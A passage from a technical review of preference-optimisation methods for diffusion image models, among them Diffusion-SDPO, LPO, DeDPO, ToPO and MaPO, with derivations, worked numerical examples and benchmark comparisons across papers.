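The version that follows the derivation did worse than the one with a constant weight, which improved all three qualities. VideoReward rated the derived version's videos highly for appearance, but they matched their prompts much less often than the original model's, and its VBench score fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the derived weight lets the model drift too far at high noise levels, where $\beta_t$ approaches zero. However, a small $\beta_t$ also shrinks the gradient, so it weakens the training signal as well as the constraint against drift. They also suggest that training is uneven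 across noise levels, which is consistent with both effects.

VideoReward supplied both the labels and the win rates, which favours any method that optimises its scores. On VBench, the constant weight gained only 0.2 points over the original model. Raters in the team's human evaluation also preferred the Flow-DPO model. Even with a constant weight, long training seriously damaged the videos while the targeted scores kept improving. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters.

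## Failures of DPO on image models, and the repairs

Image models trained with Diffusion-DPO can deteriorate while their loss improves. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and tracked the denoising errors on winners and losers separately. Both errors rose during training, but the loser's rose faster. The gap between them therefore widened and the loss fell, even as the images became oversaturated and distorted.

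### A better loss with worse denoising

A small change to the pair from the previous section reproduces this. The combined scale is still 2,000.

| | Error now | Error under the reference model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1003 | 0.1002 | +0.0001 |
| Loser | 0.1205 | 0.1199 | +0.0006 |

The two changes differ by −0.0005, which gives a reward gap of 1.0 and a loss of 0.313. In the earlier version of the example, the winner's error had fallen to 0.1000 and the loss was 0.437. The loss is now lower, although the model denoises the winner worse than it did before training. The same fault occurs in language models when DPO lowers the winner's probability.

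The denoising errors on the winner and the loser tend to rise together because one network denoises both images. A parameter change that makes it worse on the loser can easily make it worse on the winner too.

### Limiting the loser's influence

The repair in *Diffusion-SDPO* (the S stands for "safeguarded") multiplies the loser's gradient by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $e^w$ and $e^l$ as the trained model's errors on the winner and loser, and $\eta$ as the step size, the update becomes

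$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\nabla e^w - \lambda \nabla e^l\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has $\lambda = 1$. (Its logistic weight scales both gradients equally, so it does not affect the direction.) For a small step, the change in the winner's error is the dot product of its gradient and the update:

$$\Delta e^w \approx -\eta\,\big(\|\nabla e^w\|^2 - \lambda\, \nabla e^w \cdot \nabla e^l\big)$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or negative, raising the loser's error does the winner no harm and any $\lambda$ is safe. If it is positive, the winner's error stays level or falls only when

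$$\lambda \le \frac{\|\nabla e^w\|^2}{\nabla e^w \cdot \nabla e^l}$$

Suppose the winner's gradient is (1, 0) and the loser's is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the limit on $\lambda$ is 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the winner's error rises by $\eta$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it stays the same, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ it falls by $0.4\eta$. But the loser's error then falls by $0.5\eta$, so the gap between the two narrows. The limit keeps the winner's error from rising, but it does not guarantee that the model ranks the pair better.

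Calculating this limit from the full parameter gradients made each training step 72% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore use the error vectors of the noise predictions, $g^w$ and $g^l$, which the loss already requires:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

The result is capped at 1. This shortcut leaves out how the network's parameters connect the two predictions, so the guarantee for the winner no longer strictly holds. The setting $\mu$ adds a safety margin, and was set to 0.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for SDXL. Each step took less than 1% longer.

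The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts, with PickScore and HPSv2 scores multiplied by 100. ImageReward is another network that predicts human preferences.

| Model | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.88 | 26.97 | −0.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuning on winners | 21.68 | 28.38 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 0.17 |
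| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 21.74 | 28.27 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | None | 22.90 | 29.00 | 0.90 |
| SDXL | Fine-tuning on winners | 22.28 | 28.83 | 0.85 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 29.27 | 1.02 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 23.08 | 29.38 | 1.03 |

The safeguard helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 far more than SDXL. With $\mu = 0.9$, it caps the loser's contribution at a tenth of the estimated limit whenever the gradients conflict, which brings DPO closer to imitating the winners. Imitation already works well for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and still does slightly better than DPO with the safeguard on two of the three scores.

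A constant $\lambda$ raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 21.58 and its HPSv2 score to 28.03, roughly two thirds of the improvement from the adaptive version. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving the losing image less weight, and a smaller part from adjusting that weight at every step.

Fu and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model with 12 billion parameters, on 186,000 pairs of their own. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ lowered the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, from 0.66 to 0.23. At $10^{-7}$ the score stayed at 0.66 and little else changed. With the safeguard and the higher rate, the score rose to 0.71. However, they report no rate between these two for ordinary DPO, and a value in that hundredfold range might have improved the model without any safeguard.

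### Preferences that depend on the noise level

Diffusion-DPO and D3PO both assume that the better finished image was also better at every noise level. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* that the winner may have finer detail but match the prompt less well. Heavy noise hides the detail, so the loser may be the better image at high noise levels.

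Such mixed pairs are common in Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half of the winners have a lower aesthetic score than the loser in their pair, and about 40% have a lower CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Over 70% score lower on at least one of the two.

Step-level methods evaluate each intermediate image separately. An early one, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO, 2024), estimates the finished image from each noisy one and has a scoring model rate that estimate. At high noise the estimates are too blurred to score reliably, so SPO leaves out roughly the noisiest quarter of the process.

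In latent preference optimisation (LPO), Zhang and colleagues avoid the estimate by using a diffusion model as the scorer. A diffusion model already accepts noisy images, a noise level and a prompt. They add layers that compare the model's image and text features and produce a single score, then train this reward model on noisy versions of Pick-a-Pic images with the Bradley-Terry loss.

One LPO training round works as follows:

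1. Start generating an image for a prompt with the model in training.
2. At each of 20 denoising steps, draw four possible next versions from the same noisy image.
3. Score all four with the reward model.
4. If the best and worst scores differ by enough, keep those two versions as a preference pair.
5. Update the model with the same single-step loss that D3PO uses.

Both versions in a pair come from the same noisy image, so the normalising constant cancels, whereas D3PO has to ignore it. The required score difference is smaller at low noise levels, where the candidates differ less.

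The reward model still learns from labels on finished images, so it starts with the assumption that LPO is meant to avoid. To reduce the problem, Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser on two measures and was not much less attractive. This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. A stricter filter, which also required the winner to be at least as attractive as the loser, raised the aesthetic score of the final Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from 5.95 to 6.39 but lowered its GenEval score from 48.4% to 45.8%.

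| Model | Method | PickScore | GenEval | Training time (A100 GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.56 | 42.6% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 43.8% | 240 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SPO | 21.22 | 40.5% | 80 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LPO | 21.69 | 48.4% | 23 |
| SDXL | None | 21.65 | 49.4% | – |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 57.8% | 2,560 |
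| SDXL | SPO | 22.70 | 50.5% | 234 |
| SDXL | LPO | 22.86 | 59.3% | 92 |

The hours for SPO and LPO include the time spent training their reward models. LPO had the best PickScore and GenEval results on both models, while SPO mainly made images more attractive.

Preference training helps most at high noise levels. When Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on the noisiest quarter of the steps, its PickScore reached 21.54, close to the 21.69 from training on all steps. Training only on the least noisy quarter gave 20.46, slightly below the original model. This is probably because a diffusion model sets layout and style in the early, noisy steps and adds texture in the late ones, but the late steps also supplied fewer usable pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

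LPO brings back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to remove, and that reward model works only with generators that compress images in the same way. A reward model built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which shares its image encoder, from 48.6% to 56.0%. It lowered the score of SDXL, which has a different encoder, from 49.4% to 40.9%.

### Correcting machine-made labels

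Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a vision-language model choose the preferred image in each pair. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct the errors in a large set of machine labels.

For pair $i$, let $u_i$ be the reward gap in favour of the first image. The label $z_i$ is 1 if a person preferred that image and 0 otherwise, and $\hat z_i$ is the machine's label. The DPO loss for either kind of label is

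$$\ell_i(z) = -z \log \sigma(u_i) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-u_i)$$

DeDPO averages the machine-label loss over all $n$ pairs, then adds a correction from the $n_h$ pairs that people also labelled:

$$L_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) + \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big(\ell_i(z_i) - \ell_i(\hat z_i)\big)$$

Suppose the loss computed with machine labels averages 0.60 over all pairs. On the pairs that people also labelled, it averages 0.61 with the machine labels and 0.66 with the human labels. The machine labels understate the loss on those pairs by 0.05, so we add 0.05 to the overall average and get a corrected loss of 0.65. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, however bad the machine labels are.

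The correction puts great pressure on pairs where the person and the machine disagree. Pham and colleagues show that the loss is equivalent to changing the label on each human-labelled pair to

$$\hat z_i + \frac{n}{n_h}(z_i - \hat z_i)$$

With human labels on a quarter of the pairs, $n/n_h$ is 4. If the machine chose the second image and the person chose the first, the new label is $0 + 4 \times 1 = 4$. The gradient with respect to the reward gap is $\sigma(u_i)$ minus the label, so its size stays above 3 however well the model ranks the pair. In ordinary DPO, it shrinks towards zero as the ranking improves. Long training could therefore make the reward gap on these few pairs very large. Training lasted only 1,000 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 on SDXL.

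The main test used 5,000 carefully filtered pairs. It kept the human labels on 1,250, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled the rest. The scores are PickScores on PartiPrompts, a public set of 1,632 prompts.

| Labels | Loss | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine | DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
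| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine | DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |

DeDPO performed as well as training on four times as many human labels, but the differences in score are small. A lead of 0.20 on this scale means roughly a 55% chance that PickScore would rate the better model's image higher. On a second dataset, HPDv2, DeDPO and ordinary DPO with the same mixed labels differed by 0.03.

Results with worse labels also raise doubt about whether DeDPO's gains come from the added labels. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP agreed on about 50%, no better than random guessing. With CLIP's labels on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary DPO fell to 21.46 and DeDPO reached 21.90, so the correction clearly prevented harm. But random labels contain no information about preferences, so DeDPO should have done no better than DPO on the 1,250 human labels alone, which scored 21.76. On SDXL, both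 scored 22.57. The extra 0.14 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 must come from something other than CLIP's labels, such as stronger updates or chance, and it is nearly as large as the 0.15 that DeDPO gained there with Qwen's labels.

### Unequal weights for directions and image regions

Diffusion-DPO sums squared errors over the whole image, weighting every part of the error equally. Two methods from 2026 change these weights using information from the frozen reference model.

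In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it produces distortions. They trained a small diffusion model on points from a circle in 32-dimensional space, then applied DPO with points on the right half preferred. DPO moved the generated points to the right but also pushed many of them off the circle.

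To detect the risky directions, the method measures how strongly the reference model's noise prediction reacts to small changes in the noisy image. The Jacobian $J$, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes these reactions. For a prediction error $\delta$, the method replaces the usual squared length with

$$R(\delta) = \|\delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|J^\top \delta\|^2$$

If the model reacts with strength $s$ in some direction, the squared error in that direction is multiplied by $1 + \lambda s^2$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the multiplier is 8.2 for a strength of 3 and 1.008 for a strength of 0.1. Computing $J$ in full would take too much memory, so the method adds a tiny random change to the noisy image, runs the reference model once more and compares its two predictions.

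For the winner, this fits the geometric argument, since training now corrects the most damaging errors first. But the same weights apply to the loser, where the loss rewards larger errors, most strongly in the sensitive directions. The argument does not explain why that should be harmless, so the case for the method rests on its results.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method reached a PickScore of 22.01 on the HPSv2 prompts, compared with 21.55 for Diffusion-DPO. Training with the new method also lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from about 20 to 16.65, while training with Diffusion-DPO raised it. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower value means they are more alike. On SDXL, averaged over four automatic scores, the new method won 56% to 60% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO but only 52% to 54% of those with LPO.

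Wang and colleagues report that training on SDXL took 105.5 GPU hours, compared with 198.4 for Diffusion-DPO. Each step took longer, but training used only 900 steps instead of about 2,000. Zhang and colleagues give a much higher figure for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, 2,560 hours. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which may explain part of the difference. LPO, which took 92 hours, also uses LoRA, so much of its 28-fold saving over the 2,560-hour figure probably comes from the training set-up. Compared with 198.4 hours, the saving would be about half.

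The second method reweights image regions and noise levels. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, but the two images also differ in background, pose and lighting, and Diffusion-DPO spreads the training signal over all these differences.

Token-oriented preference optimisation (ToPO) adds the same noise to both images in a preference pair and records the reference model's squared error at each location. If the errors at one location are 0.1 and 0.4, their difference of 0.3 contributes to that location's weight. ToPO repeats this at four noise levels, which also shows at which levels the errors differ most between the images. It then uses the model's cross-attention, which links words in the prompt to image regions, to raise the weights of regions connected to meaningful words. The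 preference label still determines which image the update favours.

ToPO also adds a small loss on a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two images. This loss trains the model to make its noise prediction for the blend closer to its prediction for the winner than to its prediction for the loser.

In a blind study on SDXL, raters preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons, after only 500 training updates. Making the weights uniform or shuffling them hurt performance, which suggests that their placement matters. The weights show where two images differ and which words are involved, but not why someone chose the winner. If the reason was lighting that the prompt didn't mention, ToPO may reduce the weight of the regions that decided the choice.

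### Automatic scores and human judgement

Most of these results depend on scoring networks. Zhang and colleagues checked how often several of them pick the image that a person chose in Pick-a-Pic:

| Score | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 54.0% |
| CLIP score | 61.8% |
| ImageReward | 62.7% |
| HPSv2 | 64.8% |
| PickScore | 71.9% |

PickScore has an advantage because its training data came from the same collection. People who did not write the prompts also predict these choices poorly, so low agreement on single pairs partly reflects differences in taste. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces random errors but not a shared bias, such as higher scores for saturated colours.

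Scores for the same method also vary between papers. Both Fu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report ImageReward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 prompts, with 50 denoising steps and the same guidance scale:

| Training | Fu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.62 | 0.39 |

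The safeguard adds 0.45 in the paper that introduced it and 0.05 in the other, even though Wang and colleagues say they used the published weights. Each team was testing its own method. This gap makes small leads in any single paper hard to trust. In both papers, though, fine-tuning on winners beats ordinary Diffusion-DPO on this model.

Human raters mostly preferred the same methods as the automatic metrics did, though not always by as much. Wang and colleagues asked 40 people to judge 50 sets of SDXL images each, and the raters preferred the geometry-aware version for realism in 78% of comparisons and for aesthetic quality in 76%. In the LPO study, five expert raters judged images for 200 prompts and preferred LPO to both SPO and Diffusion-DPO, but its advantage in following prompts was smaller than on the benchmarks. Fu and colleagues report only automatic scores.

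Pham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, as the judge. On SDXL, it preferred DeDPO in about 57% of comparisons and DPO trained on full human labels in about 30%, with the rest tied. PickScore rated the two methods as practically equal. Without human raters, we can't tell which judge is closer to what people would choose.

### Current use in image systems

Xu and colleagues describe Diffusion-DPO as a standard starting point for training on fixed pairs. Wang and colleagues see growing interest in online reinforcement learning, and name Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025. LPO lies between the two approaches. It samples new images throughout training, as online methods do, but learns from them with a pairwise loss.

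Companies that build image generators also work on the pairwise losses. Researchers at Kuaishou helped develop LPO, and Fu and colleagues at Alibaba tested the safeguard on Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Training with ordinary DPO on about 33,000 pairs barely changed its scores, which went from 83.72 to 83.78 on DPG-Bench, a test with long, detailed prompts, and from 4.00 to 4.01 on the editing benchmark ImgEdit. With the safeguard, the scores were 84.84 and 4.11. These are research experiments and don't show whether either company uses the same losses in its commercial image products.

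## Aligning image models without a reference model

The repairs in the previous section all keep a frozen copy of the starting model. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* that this copy can hinder alignment, especially when developers want a style the starting model doesn't produce by default. Their loss, MaPO, compares the winner and loser using only the model being trained, as SimPO does for text.

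### Reference mismatch

Reference mismatch is a large gap between the images in the preference data and those the reference model tends to produce. It matters because DPO's reference model sets a separate margin for each pair. In Diffusion-DPO, the winner's lead is the loser's denoising error minus the winner's, and training widens this lead beyond what it was under the reference model:

$$e^l_\theta - e^w_\theta \;>\; e^l_{\text{ref}} - e^w_{\text{ref}}$$

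Hong and colleagues use the term "reference-chosen mismatch" for cases where the preferred style is far from what the reference model usually generates. Suppose the winner is a cartoon with a reference error of 0.140 and the loser is a photograph with a reference error of 0.100, a difference of 0.040. After some training the errors are 0.139 and 0.102, so the difference has shrunk by 0.003. Multiplying that change by a combined scale of 2,000 gives a reward gap of 6 and a DPO loss of 0.002. Training on this pair has almost stopped, although the photograph still has a much lower error than the cartoon.

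In reference-rejected mismatch, the losing image is unlike those the reference model generates. If the reference model's error is 0.100 on the winner and 0.140 on the loser, the winner's error is already 0.040 lower before training starts. Hong and colleagues conclude that further training with DPO may achieve little.

This second argument is weaker than the first. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same gradient weight, regardless of the reference model's errors on it, so Diffusion-DPO does raise the loser's error relative to the winner's. A loss without a reference model is more likely to give such a pair little weight.

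### The MaPO loss

MaPO adds a margin term to ordinary diffusion training on the winner. With $m_w$ and $m_l$ as the trained model's denoising errors on the winner and loser, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MaPO}} = m_w + \beta L_{\text{margin}}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(T\,[\phi(m_w) - \phi(m_l)]\big)$$

$$\phi(m) = \frac{m}{e^m - 1}$$

The score $\phi$ approaches 1 as the error approaches 0 and falls towards 0 as the error grows. $T$ is the number of noise levels, usually 1,000. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the margin term, which Hong and colleagues set to 0.05.

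Errors of 0.10 for the winner and 0.12 for the loser give scores of 0.951 and 0.941. The unrounded difference is 0.0096, which $T$ turns into a gap of 9.6, so the margin loss is only 0.00007. If the judge had preferred the other image, the gap would be −9.6 and the margin loss 9.6. (The team's example code halves every error first, which roughly halves these gaps.)

The gradient of the margin term is

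$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{margin}} = T\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[f(m_w)\nabla_\theta m_w - f(m_l)\nabla_\theta m_l\big], \qquad f(m) = \frac{1 + (m-1)e^m}{(e^m-1)^2}$$

where $u$ is the gap after multiplication by $T$. The 2024 paper prints this gradient with an extra minus sign, which would make training raise the winner's error.

When the winner has the lower error in the example, the margin term adds less than 0.2% to the winner's ordinary denoising gradient, so MaPO is almost the same as ordinary training on the winner. When the labels are reversed and the winner has the higher error, the margin term adds about 24 times the denoising gradient. MaPO therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the winner is harder to denoise than the loser.

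The logistic weight $\sigma(-u)$ limits suppression of the loser much sooner than the exponential in the score does. The weight drops below 0.01 once the loser's error exceeds the winner's by about 0.01. Hong and colleagues credit the exponential with preventing excessive suppression, because $f$ shrinks as the error grows, but $f$ barely changes at ordinary errors. It is 0.483 at an error of 0.10 and 0.480 at 0.12, and it falls to 0.34 only at an error of 1, roughly the average error of a network that always predicts zero noise.

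### What carries over from SimPO

For small errors, $\phi(m)$ is close to $1 - m/2$, so the gap is close to $500\,(m_l - m_w)$. The margin term is then nearly the Diffusion-DPO loss with a scale of 500 and without the two reference errors. It is also nearly the SimPO loss applied to negative denoising errors, without a target margin.

| Part | SimPO | MaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Average log-probability per token | $m/(e^m - 1)$, from the average denoising error |
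| Scale of the score | $\beta$, often 2 to 2.5 | $T$, usually 1,000 |
| Target margin | $\gamma$ | None |
| Length normalisation | Division by the number of tokens | None |
| Likelihood term on the winner | None | Denoising loss |

Despite its name, MaPO has no fixed margin that the winner must reach. Its likelihood term makes it more like ORPO, which three members of the team had devised for language models. If $-m$ replaces the average log-probability, ORPO's odds become $1/(e^m - 1)$, and multiplying them by $m$ gives MaPO's score. The multiplication keeps the score below 1, whereas the odds grow without limit as the error approaches zero.

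Length normalisation has no direct counterpart for images because all images in a training run usually have the same size. Each denoising error is already an average over the same number of values, so dividing by that number again would only change its scale.

But some images are harder to denoise than others, and this could bias MaPO much as length biases SimPO without normalisation. A clear sky is usually easier to denoise than a forest, whichever picture people prefer. Diffusion-DPO removes much of this difference by subtracting the reference model's error on each image. MaPO does not, so a pair with a detailed winner and a plain loser may get a weight near 1, while the reverse pair may get a weight near 0. Training could then favour detail in general. This is a prediction from the formula, not a reported finding.

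### Pick-Style and Pick-Safety

Hong and colleagues built two datasets to demonstrate reference mismatch. For each, they sampled 1,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite them as plain descriptions without style words. They then used SDXL to generate both images in every pair, adding different phrases before the description.

Pick-Style represents reference-chosen mismatch. The winner's prompt begins with "Disney style animated image." in the cartoon half and "Pixel art style image." in the other, while the loser's begins with "Realistic 8k image." Pick-Safety represents reference-rejected mismatch. Its prompts mention women or girls, and only the loser's has an added request for sexual content. The added phrase determines the label, so no person compared the images. SDXL can evidently produce all these styles on request, so they are a mismatch only when the prompt doesn't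 ask for them.

The team trained separate copies of SDXL on these pairs with MaPO, Diffusion-DPO and fine-tuning on the winning images. For 100 new descriptions, GPT-4o compared the models' images and chose the image that followed the description and looked more like the target style. It chose MaPO's images over those from both alternatives in more than 73% of comparisons for cartoons and in nearly all comparisons for pixel art.

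A simpler method is to ask the original SDXL for the style in the prompt. MaPO beat this in 66% of comparisons for one style and 83% for the other, so prompting alone won about a third of the time for the first style. MaPO's cartoon style also persisted when a prompt asked for a cinematic picture. The MaPO paper counts this as a success, but a user who wanted a cinematic picture would consider it a failure.

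The safety test used I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. With GPT-4o as the judge, MaPO beat fine-tuning in 92% of comparisons and Diffusion-DPO in 87%. The theory of reference-rejected mismatch doesn't explain this well. If the unsafe images had much higher errors from the start, MaPO's margin term would be close to zero and MaPO would amount to fine-tuning on the winners. The errors on safe and unsafe images were probably similar, which is plausible because SDXL made both.

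Diffusion-DPO may also have done badly for reasons other than the reference model. Hong and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 50, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 on the cartoon pairs, and none produced a convincing cartoon style when the prompt contained photographic terms. But they describe varying the learning rate only for MaPO. They trained Diffusion-DPO at $10^{-7}$, a rate at which Fu and colleagues found that it changed little on FLUX.1-dev.

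### The leaderboard and the saving in time

The 2024 paper also trained SDXL on the full Pick-a-Pic data, where the mismatch is mild, and entered the result on imgsys, a public site where anonymous users choose between images from two models. On 3 June 2024, MaPO ranked 7th among 25 methods, the original SDXL 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th. This was the paper's only human evaluation, with about 4,000 votes, or about 160 per opponent. That is too few to separate neighbouring places, but 7th and 20th are far apart. Diffusion-DPO's place below the original SDXL conflicts with the human evaluation by Wallace and colleagues, in which raters preferred the DPO version.

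Removing the reference model reduced training time by 14.5% and peak memory, not counting the model itself, by 17.5%. Each GPU could process 16 pairs at a time instead of 4. The time saving is modest because the reference model is frozen and only makes predictions, while the trained model also needs gradients.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, list 976 GPU hours for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL and 834.4 for MaPO. This is the same 14.5% saving that the MaPO paper reports, so they may have calculated the second figure from that percentage instead of measuring it.

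### Changes in the published version

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) published a revised paper under the same title at the AAAI conference. It still reports the time saving but no longer includes the 73% win rate, the leaderboard places or the names of the two kinds of mismatch.

The loss has changed as well. The score is now $\phi(m)^\beta$, the factor $T$ is gone, and the margin term has a weight of $1/\beta$. The team shows results for $\beta$ between 128 and 1,024. With $\beta = 128$, errors of 0.10 and 0.12 give scores of 0.0016 and 0.0004, and the margin term has almost no influence. As printed, the new margin term can contribute at most about 37% as much to the winner's gradient as the denoising loss does, whereas the old one could contribute 24 times as much. Results for the two versions therefore come from noticeably different methods.

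The paper argues that any good score for preference learning must be bounded, and that this helps explain why MaPO, ORPO and SimPO work. MaPO's score is bounded, but ORPO's log-odds and SimPO's log-probabilities are not.

The team replaced the original pairs with new training data. They took 20,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated images with FLUX.1-Schnell, a newer model than SDXL, and kept the images that a vision-language model rated above 5 out of 10. This produced datasets for safety, cartoon style and East Asian cultural features. Because the new images don't come from SDXL, they provide a more realistic test of mismatch than the original pairs.

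The team used the image-recognition network DINOv2 to measure the mismatch between SDXL's own images and the training images. Of the three tasks, cultural features had the lowest mismatch, and there Diffusion-DPO kept up with MaPO but improved more slowly as the dataset grew. MaPO's lead was larger for safety and largest for cartoons. This ordering supports the theory, but three tasks that also differ in other ways are limited evidence for a general rule.

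Personalisation had the greatest mismatch of all the tasks. In this task, a model learns to depict one subject, such as somebody's dog, from a few photographs. The photographs are the winners and the model's own images are the losers. The comparison covers DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, and direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which keeps a reference model.

| Method | Image quality (aesthetic score) | Match with prompt (SigLIP) | Match with subject (DINOv2) |
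|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 5.91 | 61.60 | 84.69 |
| DCO | 5.92 | 70.45 | 89.12 |
| MaPO | 5.97 | 73.60 | 89.51 |

MaPO leads on every measure, but DCO depicts the subject almost as well. Using a reference model therefore did not seriously hinder learning the subject, even where the mismatch was greatest.

For general preferences, the two versions of the paper give different scores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

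| Training of SDXL | Aesthetic score, 2024 | Aesthetic score, 2026 | PickScore, 2024 | PickScore, 2026 | HPSv2.1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 6.03 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 30.0 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 5.95 | 5.95 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 6.03 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 31.1 |
| MaPO | 6.17 | 6.34 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 31.2 |

MaPO improved most between the versions, perhaps because of the new loss. Even in the newer results, it clearly beats Diffusion-DPO only on the aesthetic score.

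### Comparisons in later papers

Two later papers compare MaPO with Diffusion-DPO while proposing other losses. Both of the new losses keep the reference model.

Lu and colleagues propose SmPO-Diffusion, which changes how much each pair affects training. PickScore rates both images, and the ratings give a probability $p$ that the winner is really better. The method then multiplies the reward gap by $10\,(2p - 1)$. This multiplier is 2 at $p = 0.6$ and 0 at $p = 0.5$, so a pair with no clear winner has no effect.

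SmPO-Diffusion also replaces the random noise in Diffusion-DPO. It runs the sampler backwards from the finished image for up to nine steps and then makes one correction to estimate a noisy version that the model could have passed through while generating the image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the median PickScore from 21.29 to 21.87, and weighting the pairs raised it to 22.08. Every version used the reference model, so these gains came from better estimates and labels.

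Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, change the shape of the DPO loss. Their method, DMPO, reverses the direction of the KL divergence between the trained model and the ideal one. With $u$ as the usual reward gap and $\alpha$ as a small constant, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DMPO}} = \sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\alpha} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha}$$

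With $\alpha = 0.01$, DMPO's loss has its minimum at a gap of 4.6, so training doesn't widen the gap forever. As the ranking of a pair gets worse and the gap falls from 0 to −3, the size of DMPO's gradient shrinks from 1.15 to 0.34, whereas DPO's grows from 0.5 to 0.95. DMPO should therefore react less to wrong labels, but also less to the model's real errors.

Reversing the divergence makes a model concentrate on the most common kind of preferred output. In a toy experiment where the preferred points formed two groups in a 6 to 4 ratio, DMPO concentrated on the larger group, while DPO spread its points more evenly. For images, this could mean sharper results that reflect minority tastes less well.

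Both papers scored versions of SDXL on the HPSv2 test prompts. Lu and colleagues report medians. The table shows Li and colleagues' PickScores multiplied by 100.

| Training of SDXL | PickScore, Lu | Aesthetic, Lu | ImageReward, Lu | PickScore, Li | Aesthetic, Li | ImageReward, Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.75 | 6.11 | 0.88 | 22.71 | 6.11 | 0.67 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 23.13 | 6.11 | 1.18 | 23.14 | 6.15 | 0.96 |
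| MaPO | 22.81 | 6.31 | 1.22 | 22.79 | 6.21 | 0.78 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 23.62 | 6.26 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| DMPO | – | – | – | 23.20 | 6.19 | 1.02 |

MaPO has the highest aesthetic score in both papers, but its PickScore is barely above that of the original SDXL and clearly below Diffusion-DPO's. The HPS and CLIP scores also favour Diffusion-DPO in both papers, while the ImageReward results are mixed. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Li and colleagues report a PickScore of 22.13 for MaPO and 22.56 for Diffusion-DPO, whereas the published MaPO paper reports 22.9 for both. Two members of the DMPO team, Meihua Dang and Stefano Ermon, had also helped develop Diffusion-DPO. The SmPO-Diffusion team shares no members with the Diffusion-DPO team, but its scores for MaPO and Diffusion-DPO show much the same pattern.

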